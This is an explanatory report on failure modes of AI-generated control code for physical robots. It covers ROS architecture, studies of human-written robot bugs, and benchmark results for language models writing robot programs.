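# Failure modes of AI-generated control code for physical robots

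## How robot control code works and where AI now writes it

Control code is software whose output moves a robot. It ranges from motor loops that run many times a second to a short script that has an arm clear a table. Engineers have written such code by hand for decades, in general-purpose languages such as C++ and Python or in robot manufacturers' proprietary languages. Language models now write some of it. Generated code is control code that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviews it before it runs. Mistakes in control code matter more than mistakes in most other software because an arm, a legged robot or a drone that moves wrongly can strike someone.

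### From an instruction to a motor current

Several layers of software turn a command such as "move the arm to the cup" into the motion of a robot arm bolted to a table.

The task script sets the order of steps: find the cup in the camera image, move the gripper above it, descend, and close the fingers. It typically issues a new instruction every few seconds. These instructions refer to objects and positions, and every position needs a coordinate frame, which is the origin and axes from which it is measured. One frame is fixed to the base of the arm and another to the camera.

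A motion planner turns the position into a path. It computes the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place (inverse kinematics), checks for collisions, and assigns a time to each point on the path. It runs once per movement and usually takes between tens of milliseconds and a few seconds. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes one version, AMP1, built at Apple. AMP1 takes a list of timed gripper poses, interpolates smoothly between them, and computes joint angles for every step. It rejects the whole trajectory if any step misses its pose by more than a tolerance or exceeds a joint's speed limit. Otherwise it sends the robot one set of joint targets per step, at 15 to 30 steps a second in the paper's simulations.

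The control loop follows those targets. ROS's *Controller Manager* documentation describes the usual cycle, which reads the state of the hardware, updates the controllers and writes commands back. Each cycle's computation must finish by a deadline for its result to be safe to use. ros2_control's *Running Controllers Asynchronously* explains that at 100 cycles a second, reading, computing and writing must all fit within 10 milliseconds, so a controller that needs 15 milliseconds would disrupt everything else in the loop.

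Some arms run control code much more often. Franka Robotics, whose arms are common in research laboratories, has the user supply a function and runs it 1,000 times a second. According to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the function can return joint torques, joint positions or velocities, or gripper positions or velocities. Franka's own controller calculates the torques needed to carry out a position command, but the user's code must calculate them if it sends torque commands.

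The arm also checks the commands it receives. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, it smooths over commands that break a "recommended" condition and aborts the motion at once if they break a "necessary" one. It also stops after 20 missed commands in a row, according to Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page. This safeguard is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if fresh commands or sensor data fail to arrive. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers about a centimetre in the 20 milliseconds it takes to miss 20 commands.

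Below the control loop, a motor driver at each joint turns the command into electric current. Drivers commonly do this 10,000 times a second or more. The manufacturer supplies the drivers' firmware, and the AI systems described below do not modify it.

The safety controller is a device separate from this stack that monitors the emergency-stop button, the guard doors and often the speed of the joints, typically at intervals of a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. When a reading crosses a safety limit (a bound on speed, force, position or time that the robot must not exceed near people or equipment), the controller stops the motors regardless of what the stack commands. Unlike a speed check in a planner, its functions are safety-rated, which means that engineers built and assessed them to a stated probability of dangerous failure.

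### Nodes, messages and callbacks

Much of this software runs on the Robot Operating System, or ROS, an open-source framework that *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for robotics; ROS 2 is the current generation. ROS splits a robot's software into separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels. A node declares which channels it listens to and supplies a callback for each, a function that runs when a message arrives. (Callbacks can also run on a timer.) Here is a small node for the cup:

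```python
class CupFollower(Node):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__("cup_follower")
        self.target = self.create_publisher(PoseStamped, "arm_target", 10)
        self.create_subscription(PoseStamped, "cup_pose", self.on_cup, 10)

    def on_cup(self, msg):            # the callback
        msg.pose.position.z += 0.10   # aim 10 cm above the cup
        self.target.publish(msg)
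```

A camera node publishes the cup's position on the channel `cup_pose`. Each new position triggers `on_cup`, which adds ten centimetres to the third coordinate and publishes the result on `arm_target`, where the planner reads it.

Much of what can go wrong with this node can't be seen in its own code. If the camera node spells the channel `cup_position`, neither program reports an error and the arm never moves. If another node also publishes on `arm_target`, the planner receives both sets of targets. In *ROSTrans*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well language models convert code from the first generation of ROS to the second, using 108 tasks from more than 70 open-source projects. They found that many important properties become visible only once the nodes start up and communicate.

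Models usually read these connections correctly. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* tested a range of models with 29,406 questions about ROS 2 systems. The weakest model answered 95% correctly, and the strongest made no errors. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 were about whether two given nodes exchange messages.

### Three ways in which models write control code

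In the most familiar arrangement, a model acts as a developer's assistant, drafting code that an engineer reviews and tests before it reaches a robot. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four experienced engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs ABB industrial arms for its customers' production lines. Customer code may not leave the company, so the engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an open-weight model on a local server. They write in RAPID, ABB's programming language, and run their programs in a simulated copy of the robot cell before anyone loads them onto the customer's machine.

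So in principle, an engineer sees the code before the robot moves. But the engineers at AKE delegated every change to the agent, even adding a comma, and the agent often regenerated large parts of the code in response, sometimes whole modules. An engineer must then either reread all the regenerated code or trust it. The agent also had no access to the simulator, and the engineers complained that it worked from the code alone, without taking the real conditions of the cell into account. They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The tool was new to them and the model was well behind the strongest of 2026, so these results are better evidence of how engineers perform when they first use such an assistant than of what such assistants can do.

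In the code-as-policy approach, a model writes a program for the task at hand and the robot runs it, often with no human reading it first. Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google set out the idea in *Code as Policies* (2022). They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example commands written as comments, each followed by Python that carried it out. Given a new command, Codex wrote Python in the same style, calling functions that report where objects are and functions that move the robot. For the command to move right until an apple comes into view, it wrote a loop that sets a sideways velocity for as long as the detector reports no apple, with no limit on time or distance.

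Liang and colleagues' software ran a program only if it contained no import statements, no variables starting with two underscores and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that execute arbitrary text. These checks protect the computer but do not restrict where the arm goes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge among the limitations that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori".

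Code as policy has since returned with coding agents, which are language models that write a program, run it, read the output and write the next one. The early systems relied on functions that people had tuned by hand, such as one that stacks a list of objects in order. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed such functions and left the agents with lower-level components, such as a solver for joint angles and a tool that outlines objects in an image. Success rates fell as the hand-made functions were removed, but the agents recovered much of the loss through repeated attempts with feedback. The shift also raises a safety concern, because the lower the level at which a model works, the more of the geometry is handled by code that nobody has tested before.

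In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes and runs programs throughout the task. During one assembly run, it wrote a script that fitted a plane to depth-camera points on a pin in the gripper and computed a corrected horizontal target of (0.51325, −0.15820) metres. The next motion request used these coordinates, rounded to four decimal places, and no person checked the calculation. The request went through the arm's controller, which runs independently of the model and generates joint movements within workspace and motion limits. The controller reported that the arm had not quite reached the target, and the agent adjusted the target and continued.

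Bagherieh and colleagues use the label "code-as-policies" only for programs that a model completes before the robot starts, and they classify agents that keep writing code during the task, such as AMP1, separately. The distinction matters for performance but less for oversight, because in both cases the robot can act on code that no person has read.

Agents can also write tools for later use. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two agents. A programming agent writes, tests and revises functions such as "pick and place". An execution agent looks at the scene and calls one function at a time, and each call runs a complete motion, from approach and grasp to placement and retreat. A new version joins the collection of tools only after it passes validation, and the collection does not change during evaluation. To get from picking up rigid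 objects to folding a shirt, one of the researchers guided the programming agent through seven revisions of a single tool, each with its own unit tests (small automatic tests of individual functions).

Here people have time to read the code before the robot uses it, because the tool is written before the task begins, but the procedure doesn't require them to. The code has to pass tests, and the researcher directed the revisions in ordinary language.

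The distinction between one-off programs and reusable tools is already becoming less clear. Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a folder for whatever it found useful while practising 42 simulated tasks. After two rounds of practice, the folders for 39 of the tasks held a library of code, which AMP1 imported in later attempts instead of working out the procedure again. Unlike a mistake in a one-off program, a mistake in a library recurs each time something calls the faulty code.

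### Learned policies have no program to inspect

Unlike control code, a learned policy is a neural network, trained on recordings of robots at work, that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motions. The best-known examples are vision-language-action models. Fu and colleagues list a lack of interpretability among these models' weaknesses. When such a model swings the arm the wrong way, an engineer cannot search for the faulty line, and static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, does not apply. The control loop, the motor drivers and the safety controller still sit beneath the policy, so limits enforced there apply to it as they do to a program.

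Bagherieh and colleagues note that in some mixed systems, an agent handles the plan and delegates the motion to a vision-language-action model, so a reviewer can read the plan but not how the model controls the grasp. A general-purpose model can also steer an arm by outputting one gripper target after another, which produces a log of commands but no control program. Ge and colleagues used this method as their comparison.

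### From defect to harm

A defect is a mistake in the code. A failure is the wrong behaviour when the faulty code runs. A hazard is a situation in which the robot could hurt someone or break something, and harm is the injury or damage. A defect does not always lead to harm. The faulty line may never run, it may run while the motors are off, or the arm may lurch when nobody is within reach.

The cup node illustrates the chain. Suppose the camera hangs above the table and reports the cup's position in its own coordinate frame. By ROS convention, the frame's third axis points out of the lens, which here means straight down. The line of code that should raise the target by ten centimetres now lowers it by ten. The program still starts without errors and publishes well-formed messages. On a screen, a marker appears slightly too low, or a drawn gripper's fingers pass through a drawn table. On a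 real arm, the gripper drives down onto the cup and the hand of anyone reaching for it.

Reading the node's code won't reveal the mistake, because whether the code is right depends on how the camera is mounted. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, calls this kind of physical grounding the central bottleneck for robots, because code is discrete and symbolic, while its execution is continuous and depends on calibration, contact and the shape of the robot.

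Other layers may still stop the defect. A planner whose model of the scene includes the table rejects the target, so the only result is an error message. AMP1's automatic checks cover reach and speed but leave collision checking to the language model, so a target like this one could pass. Bagherieh and colleagues report that most of the trouble on real arms came from collisions, chiefly with the table, the walls of a bin and the arm itself. The Franka arm they used has a collision reflex that interrupts motion when the estimated outside force exceeds a threshold, but only after contact. Their software also lets the model's code request recovery from the resulting error and continue.

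How do the defects in generated code compare with those in code people write? Which tests, checks and review practices catch the defects that can hurt someone?

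## What studies of human-written robot software found

Comparing generated code with human-written code requires a record of what goes wrong in human-written code. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) provides one for ROS, with 221 bugs from seven systems, including a small wheeled base called Kobuki, drivers for Universal Robots and Motoman industrial arms, a bridge between ROS and drone autopilots, and the library that converts positions from one coordinate frame to another.

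The researchers searched issue trackers, pull requests and commit histories, and met to decide whether unclear cases were mistakes or deliberate design choices. Two people independently labelled each bug, and the whole group settled disagreements. When they relabelled a sample of 30 bugs at the end, six had one label missing or wrong, so small differences between the counts below mean little.

Timperley and colleagues also made the bugs reproducible. Old ROS code seldom runs on a current computer, because it may depend on up to a hundred packages that have changed since. For each bug, they used the public index of ROS packages from that date to fetch the right versions, then stored the result as a Docker image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Anyone can use these images to try a new testing tool on the real bugs.

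### Mostly ordinary mistakes

More than half of the bugs, 123 of 221, involved general programming mistakes such as a wrong operator, a loop that never ends or a badly copied block of code. Another 77 involved building and installing the software. Changes elsewhere, such as in a library the code relied on, played a part in 37, and wrong run-time configuration in 28. Concurrency and the robot's model of the world, which includes physical units and coordinate frames, were each involved in 20. A bug could carry several labels, so the counts add up to more than 221. Timperley and colleagues conclude that ROS developers mostly make the same mistakes as other developers, and that general-purpose tools could in theory have caught many of them.

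Most bugs in drone software also seem to be ordinary software bugs. Wang and colleagues, in *An exploratory study of autopilot software bugs in unmanned aerial vehicles*, examined 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two best-known open-source autopilots, and classed only 168 as specific to drones.

Programming mistakes that are not specific to robotics can have physical effects on a robot. An error in a velocity calculation made a Kobuki base turn right when it was told to back up slowly while turning left. Another Kobuki bug repeatedly converted a decimal number to a short integer, and the lost precision sometimes sent the base in the opposite direction.

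### Failures that appear when the robot runs

Of the 219 bugs that developers had fixed, 156 (71%) caused a failure only when the software started up or ran. Compiling the code successfully is therefore a weak test of whether it works. Static analysis may have found some of these bugs without running the robot, since it can detect some memory errors and race conditions (defects whose effect depends on the order in which concurrent operations run). Only 15 of the 156 fixes came with a new or changed test.

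Timperley and colleagues also traced how each bug affected the robot as a whole. They found that 106 bugs had no meaningful effect, in most cases because the software failed to build. Among the other 115 bugs, 44 made the robot move or act wrongly, 42 took away some function, and 26 left the robot unresponsive to its operator.

In 36 of the 44 cases of wrong behaviour, the faulty program kept running and produced wrong results rather than crashing or freezing. Neither a monitor that restarts dead nodes nor a watchdog that only checks whether commands keep arriving would have detected these failures. Timperley and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on people to spot such failures, because it is hard to specify a robot's correct physical behaviour in a form that a program can check.

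The repairs were much simpler than the failures. Nearly two thirds changed a single file, and more than half changed 12 lines or fewer.

### Faults in the connections

A ROS system can behave incorrectly even when each of its nodes is correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied only these interaction bugs in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*. They used keyword searches and manual checks to find 364 of them among 1,402 closed bug reports from ten active ROS 2 projects, then analysed a random third (121 bugs).

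Of these, 83 arose inside the ROS system, between programs. The most common cause among them was an incorrectly built network of nodes, which accounted for 23 bugs, or 19% of the whole sample. In eight of the 23, two programs used different names for the same channel, as in the `cup_pose` example earlier. Seven involved namespaces, the prefixes that separate one robot's channels from another's. In the other eight, the developer had set up a node or channel incorrectly.

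The second type, with 18 bugs, involved the interface between software and hardware. Half of these came from mismanaged resources. In one case, the configuration assigned the same joint to several controllers, and control of the arm failed. The remaining 20 bugs involved the robot's surroundings, including nine in collision detection. One of these nine left an obstacle's shape out of the motion planner's scene, so the arm could hit the obstacle.

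Chen and colleagues identified 22 repair patterns that cover 73 of the 121 bugs, or 60%. Correcting the name fixed all eight naming mismatches, and adding a synchronisation mechanism fixed seven of the twelve thread-synchronisation bugs. The 60% figure is encouraging for automatic repair, though perhaps less so than it first appears, because some patterns are very broad (one is "adjust software") and a pattern helps only after someone has worked out what is wrong.

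Issue trackers are a poor source for studying problems in connecting components, since people mostly use them to report faults in a single component. Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, therefore studied ROS Answers, for years the main forum where ROS developers asked for help. They filtered 67,189 questions for those with an accepted answer and relevant keywords, then read relevant ones until new questions stopped changing their categories. They read 228 questions and identified 12 categories with 50 sub-categories.

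The problem in one question was another mismatched channel name, `imu_data` instead of `imu/data`. A different developer had two cameras feeding a node that computed depth from each pair of images. Each node worked as its programmer intended, but by the time the depth node finished, newer images had pushed the original pair out of the queue, so the program that needed both images and the depth result together kept skipping frames.

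Canelas and colleagues then reviewed 18 analysis techniques published between 2018 and 2022. The techniques addressed 23 of the 50 sub-categories, often only for particular robots. None addressed timeliness problems, such as the overflowing queue.

Configuration and interface bugs are common in self-driving software too. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two large open-source driving systems, and Canelas and colleagues report that 27% of these were misconfigurations. Tang and colleagues studied 235 bugs in openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars. The largest group, at 31%, concerned the interface to different car models, followed by planning and control at 26%, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix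 Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) analyzed 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware and found that corrections to how data moves through the program recurred across many symptoms.

### A steering angle read as a turning rate

One hardware bug in Chen and colleagues' sample, found in a ROS 2 controller for vehicles that steer with their wheels, as a car does, shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. Controllers can be chained so that one writes its output directly into the next, and the steering controller has two inputs for this purpose, one for forward speed and one for steering. The steering input's name and documentation presented it as a position, meaning the angle to which the wheels should turn, but the code treated it as a velocity.

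Both quantities are ordinary floating-point numbers, so the compiler has no reason to object. The difference is one of meaning. A steering angle δ is in radians, whereas the rate ω at which the vehicle's body turns is in radians per second. In the simplest model of a steered vehicle, with speed v and distance L between the axles, they are related by

ω = (v / L) · tan δ, and so δ = arctan(ωL / v).

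In an invented example, a vehicle has one metre between its axles. The first controller outputs 0.3, meaning a wheel angle of 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. The steering controller treats this as a turning rate of 0.3 radians per second and calculates a wheel angle to match. At two metres per second it sets the wheels to 8.5 degrees, and the vehicle runs wide of the curve. At half a metre per second it sets them to 31 degrees, and the vehicle cuts the corner. At about one metre per second the vehicle steers almost perfectly, so testing only at that speed would not reveal the error.

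Changing either the code or the label could have repaired the fault. The documentation of ROS's *steering_controllers_library* for a release still in support lists the input as `angular/velocity`, in radians per second, which suggests that the maintainers kept the behaviour and corrected the label. An earlier sentence on the same page still calls the input a "steering angle position". A programmer who stops reading there, or a language model that draws on that sentence, can recreate the mismatch by writing code that sends an angle instead of an angular velocity. ROS's changelog also records two fixes to the steering calculation, one in September 2024 for infinite turning radius and one in October for converting the vehicle's motion into a steering angle.

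### How the categories line up

Chen and colleagues classified the steering bug as an incorrect hardware interface. Timperley and colleagues' scheme puts unit errors under models of the world, so the bug could equally have gone there. Canelas and colleagues would probably have classified it as a mismatch in what a message means. The studies' categories therefore match only roughly. In the table, "no category" means that the researchers did not count such bugs separately, though they may have counted some under another heading.

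| Study and sample | Units and frames | Timing | Concurrency | Safety limits | Interfaces and configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timperley and colleagues: 221 ROS bugs | Part of "models" (20) | Counted with concurrency | 20, including timing | No category | Run-time configuration (28) |
| Chen and colleagues: 121 interaction bugs | No category | Counted with synchronisation | Synchronisation (12), callback scheduling (4) | No category; nearest is collision detection (9) | Configuration (30), misuse of ROS interfaces (17), hardware interfaces (5) |
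| Canelas and colleagues: 228 forum questions | Physical units; wrong, missing or duplicate frame conversions | "Timeliness": queues, message rates, stale data | Race conditions at launch | No category; nearest is bounds on message values | The subject of the whole study |
| Wang and colleagues: 569 drone bugs, 168 drone-specific | No category; nearest is "math" | No category | No category | "Limit" | "Parameter", "inconsistency" |
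| *Avis*: 215 drone bugs | No category | No category | Inside "other" | No category | No category |
| Tang and colleagues: 235 openpilot bugs | No category | No category | No category | No category | Interface to car models (31%) |

A second sample of drone bugs comes from *Avis* (2021), a tool that looks for unsafe responses to sensor faults. To prepare for it, its designers sorted bug reports from ArduPilot and PX4 into semantic, memory, sensor and other bugs.

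The column for safety limits has the fewest entries. Only Wang and colleagues have a category close to it, which covers limits on parameters. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) gives the example of a setting that wrongly accepts negative values. A parameter limit may protect a person, or it may only protect the aircraft from a typing error.

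The other samples also include missing limits, but under different headings. One bug in *ROBUST* let a paused Motoman arm resume moving immediately. Wrong joint limits in the descriptions of two industrial arms let them collide with themselves or attempt impossible positions, and a Kobuki base without smoothed acceleration did wheelies when commanded to move. The empty cells reflect how researchers sorted the bugs and are not evidence that robots seldom lack safety limits.

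Timing has a similar problem because only Canelas and colleagues give it its own category. The other studies group it with concurrency or don't label it, so it's unclear from these studies how often a control loop misses its deadline.

### Bugs that never reach a dataset

Nearly all of these bugs entered the samples only after someone had noticed them, reported them in public and seen them resolved. Chen and colleagues dropped any bug that had no available fix or that they could not fully understand. *Avis* started with 394 reports, then excluded 29 about development tools and another 150 that were duplicates, false alarms, unrelated to the control firmware or too vague to reproduce.

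Rare timing faults are especially likely to go unrecorded at this stage. Suppose an arm hesitates once in a thousand cycles, when a camera message happens to arrive during another calculation. The operator may blame the camera. If she does file a report, the maintainer tries the program, sees nothing unusual and closes the issue. None of the studies measured how many faults are lost this way, but the 20 concurrency bugs in *ROBUST* are a minimum count.

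Researchers who searched for bugs directly found many that nobody had reported. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that tests self-driving software in simulation by automatically varying traffic scenarios many times. The tool found 17 previously unknown bugs in Autoware, one of the two systems whose public records Garcia and colleagues had studied two years earlier. For drones, *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* compared the repositories of ArduPilot and PX4 with simulated flights and found that sensor bugs were more frequent and more damaging than the repositories indicated.

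*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) lists more such defects in the same two autopilots, both of which have had years of use and scrutiny. These are logic flaws in how the autopilots handle commands. PX4, for instance, allows the home position to change during flight. A mission can give altitudes relative to home, so the waypoint that the drone is already flying towards can suddenly refer to a different height. In ArduPilot, one command handler does not check which component a message is addressed to, so an instruction meant for another device on board can affect the flight controller.

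These studies cover almost no proprietary software. Manufacturers don't publish the bug lists of their robot controllers, and confidentiality rules like those at AKE Technologies keep integrators from publishing theirs. *ROBUST* covers industrial arms only through the open-source packages that connect them to ROS. Canelas and colleagues acknowledge that industrial settings may have misconfigurations of their own that never become public.

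The counts also depend on which open-source projects the researchers chose. Chen and colleagues searched for words such as "topic" and "callback", which favours bugs that developers describe in those terms. Their 19% is a share of interaction bugs, not of all robot bugs. Timperley and colleagues chose systems that their team knew well, and they warn against generalising from the numbers. Their sample can still show that a given kind of mistake occurs in real robot software.

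A failure's frequency is also a poor guide to its danger. *ROBUST* has 54 build failures and 44 cases of wrong movement or action, but a program that fails to build cannot move a robot. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 27 bugs crashed the software and only seven prevented the robot from stopping properly. One of those seven left a mobile robot repeating its last velocity command after an unhandled error, so it kept driving. The danger of a software crash depends on what the lower layers do when commands stop. A wheeled base with a working watchdog halts, while a drone may fall. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to software bugs in ArduPilot and PX4.

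These datasets also count bugs without recording how many programs people wrote or how many attempts they needed, so they cannot provide a human failure rate to compare with a language model's pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Programmers had tested most of the code before it was published, whereas benchmarks usually score a model's first draft. The datasets can be used to compare the kinds of mistakes people and models make and the symptoms those mistakes produce, but determining whether models make more or fewer mistakes than people requires an experiment that gives both the same tasks.

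## How often AI-generated robot code fails, and at what stage

Success rates for generated robot code vary widely, so the stage at which the code fails and the conditions that change the result are more informative than any single rate. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, on 90 simulated puzzles for robot arms. The model solved 86% of them when it could read the simulator's exact state and start over, and 43% when it had camera images and a single attempt.

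### Code that builds and then fails

The most detailed breakdown by stage comes from ROSTrans, a ROS conversion benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. For each of the 108 tasks, they removed the body of one or more functions from ROS 1 code (a median of 13 lines) and left a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model had to return complete ROS 2 files. They then placed those files in a fixed copy of a working ROS 2 package, so a model could not pass by weakening the tests or changing the build settings. The tests start the nodes, send them messages, call their services and check the replies. For every task, an empty function failed the tests and the reference solution passed them.

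Six models made five independent attempts at each task, with no feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@1, at 10.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 10.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest, at 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the top score runs from 5.6% to 16.9%, so the order of the models is uncertain. Every attempt by every model failed on 85 of the tasks.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
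| Passed every test | 254 | 7.8% |
| Built, then failed when run | 1,828 | 56.5% |
| Failed to build | 844 | 26.1% |
| Missing or incomplete files | 273 | 8.4% |
| Timeout or error in the test system | 38 | 1.2% |

If the researchers had checked only whether the code compiled, they would have counted those 1,828 failures as successes. Most of the human-written bugs in *ROBUST* also caused failures only at start-up or later.

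Many of the failures were mundane errors that an engineer would see immediately on running the program once. Of the 844 failed builds, 627 stopped at a missing header or message package, and 483 of the runtime failures occurred because the program could not find a Python module. The models seldom invented a package. The missing ones were mostly real ROS 1 packages that the models had kept from the original program when they should have dropped or replaced them. The models also couldn't add a package that their solution needed, because the list of dependencies was fixed.

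The other large group is more worrying. In 1,034 attempts, about a third of the total, the node started but then behaved differently from what the test expected. One task called for a program that requests a list of albums from a music server and then requests the titles on each album. The model's version used valid ROS 2 calls but made only one request and never fetched the titles. If the server held a list of obstacles and the shape of each one, the same mistake would leave a motion planner without the shapes.

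Results also depended on which ROS mechanism a task used. All 300 attempts at tasks in which one node requests a service from another failed. To check that these tasks were solvable, one of the researchers wrote solutions to two of them without looking at the reference, and both passed the first time. On tasks whose tests used actions, the ROS mechanism for long-running commands such as driving to a point, one of 270 attempts passed. The pass rate was 2.9% on tasks whose tests checked conversions between coordinate frames. No task moves a physical robot or measures the quality of its motion, so ROSTrans tests whether nodes work together but not whether an arm would go to the right place.

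Zhao and colleagues then let three models see what happened when their code ran and try again, up to three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12 of the 108 tasks at first, then 32, 44 and finally 53 (49.1%) after successive retries. It repaired 41 of the 96 tasks it had first failed. GPT-5.5 reached 47.2%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus, a weaker model, levelled off at 25.9%. This kind of repair needs tests that start the nodes and check their messages, but few of the fixes in *ROBUST* came with new tests of any kind.

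### Programs that move an arm

In *CaP-X*, Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. They varied the functions available to the model across four levels. At the first and easiest level, the simulator supplied exact object positions and the model could call ready-made functions for whole actions. At the second, the positions came from image-recognition software, which makes mistakes. At the third, the model had only the components of the ready-made functions, with descriptions and examples of their use. The fourth level removed the examples.

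Average success fell at every step, partly because some code crashed and partly because some programs ran without error but did not complete the task. At the hardest level, each model wrote one program and could not revise it. No model matched the 88.5% success rate of scripts that human experts had written with the same functions.

Most of the models did better when they could read the program's printed output and error messages and then write more code. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone, but results improved when a second model described in words what had changed in the scene. With that help, models working from low-level components could match models that had the ready-made functions.

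Another weakness of programs written before the robot moves is that they must anticipate whatever happens during the task. Ge and colleagues measured the effect with URAI, the system described earlier in which one agent writes tools and another calls them. In one condition, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra inspected a simulated scene, tried some dry runs and wrote a single program that called the tools. The program could branch on the values the tools returned, but it ran without further input from the model. It succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%). When the same models called the same tools one at a time and decided what to do next after each motion, they succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%).

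The experiment is small, with five tasks and five episodes per task for each model. One task, swapping blocks, accounts for half of the difference. Without it, deciding after each motion still scores higher, at 19 of 40 against 11 of 40. But deciding after each motion makes oversight harder, because there is never a complete program for someone to read before the arm moves.

Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, looked at what goes wrong in the programs themselves. They tested eight models on simulated arms, ran each of 216 combinations of task, instruction and model 50 times, and sorted the failures into four kinds:

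- *Nonsense*: the output will not run, for instance because the model mixed explanatory text into the code.
- *Disorder*: the steps come in the wrong order, so the gripper opens before it reaches the bin.
- *Infeasible*: the target lies beyond the arm's reach, and the arm stops at the edge of its workspace with the movement unfinished.
- *Badpose*: the gripper arrives at the right place but at the wrong angle, and pushes the object aside or damages it.

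The models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to DeepSeek-V3 and are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. The failure categories are still useful because they carry different risks. In a *Nonsense* failure the arm never moves, whereas in a *Badpose* failure the moving gripper touches something at an unintended angle. *Nonsense* caused most of the two weakest models' failures. *Badpose* dominated once more detailed instructions had removed the other problems. Better models and clearer instructions may therefore remove the harmless failures first.

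Something similar seems to hold for generated code in general. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 studies and describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers. Respondents found syntax errors easiest to fix. Misread requests, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were harder to diagnose, and these mistakes also most resemble those of human programmers.

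### Results for newer models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and agent software on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The agents had colour images but no depth sensor, and no ready-made functions for recognising objects or choosing a grasp. They could write code, see the result and revise the code during an attempt. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Claude Opus 5 was second at 49.3%.

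In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the arm was not confirmed to have reached the right area. In 77 it reached the area but was not confirmed to have control of the object, and in 122 it reached the area but did not complete the step or later undid it. For the three strongest combinations, though, more than half of the failures came after the arm had reached the right area, and involved dropped objects, imprecise contact and bad placement. As with the old models in *RoboInspector*, the better systems fail later, when the gripper is more likely to be touching or holding something.

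Models whose first programs perform about equally well can differ widely after feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write programs for five simulated tasks, such as hanging up a wrench and inserting a USB-C plug. They ran one model at three levels of reasoning effort, and every model revised each program twice after seeing how it ran. Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 all scored between 43% and 45% with their first programs. After the revisions, they scored 74%, 64%, 48% and 46%, respectively. Opus 5.5 wrote the best first programs, scoring 67%, and reached 77% after revision. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that writing a plausible program and repairing it from evidence are distinct abilities.

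Repair is hard partly because the mistake often comes well before the visible failure. In a separate experiment on the wrench task, the model received a report only on the outcome of each episode. It kept changing the final reach, although the fault was in an earlier estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. Its programs succeeded 7% of the time. With a report on each step, such as locating the ring, success rose to 90%. With reports on individual motions, success was only 45%, because those reports left out steps that involve no motion.

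Newer models also finish many tabletop tasks on real robot arms. Jia and colleagues, whose agent writes and revises programs throughout the task, report success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight task configurations. When GPT-6 Astra chose the tools in URAI, Ge and colleagues' two-armed robot served hot dogs and poured blocks in all ten trials of each task. It folded clothes in eight of ten trials and tossed blocks into a bowl in seven of ten.

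### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a commercial four-legged robot to retrieve a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried the programming tasks alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

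Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds in total on the four tasks that both human teams completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. That made it about 19 times as fast as the quicker team. The study's tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and its lidar, a laser distance sensor, and writing a program to detect the ball. Opus 4.7 wrote about 1,000 lines of code in all, a tenth of what the team with Claude produced.

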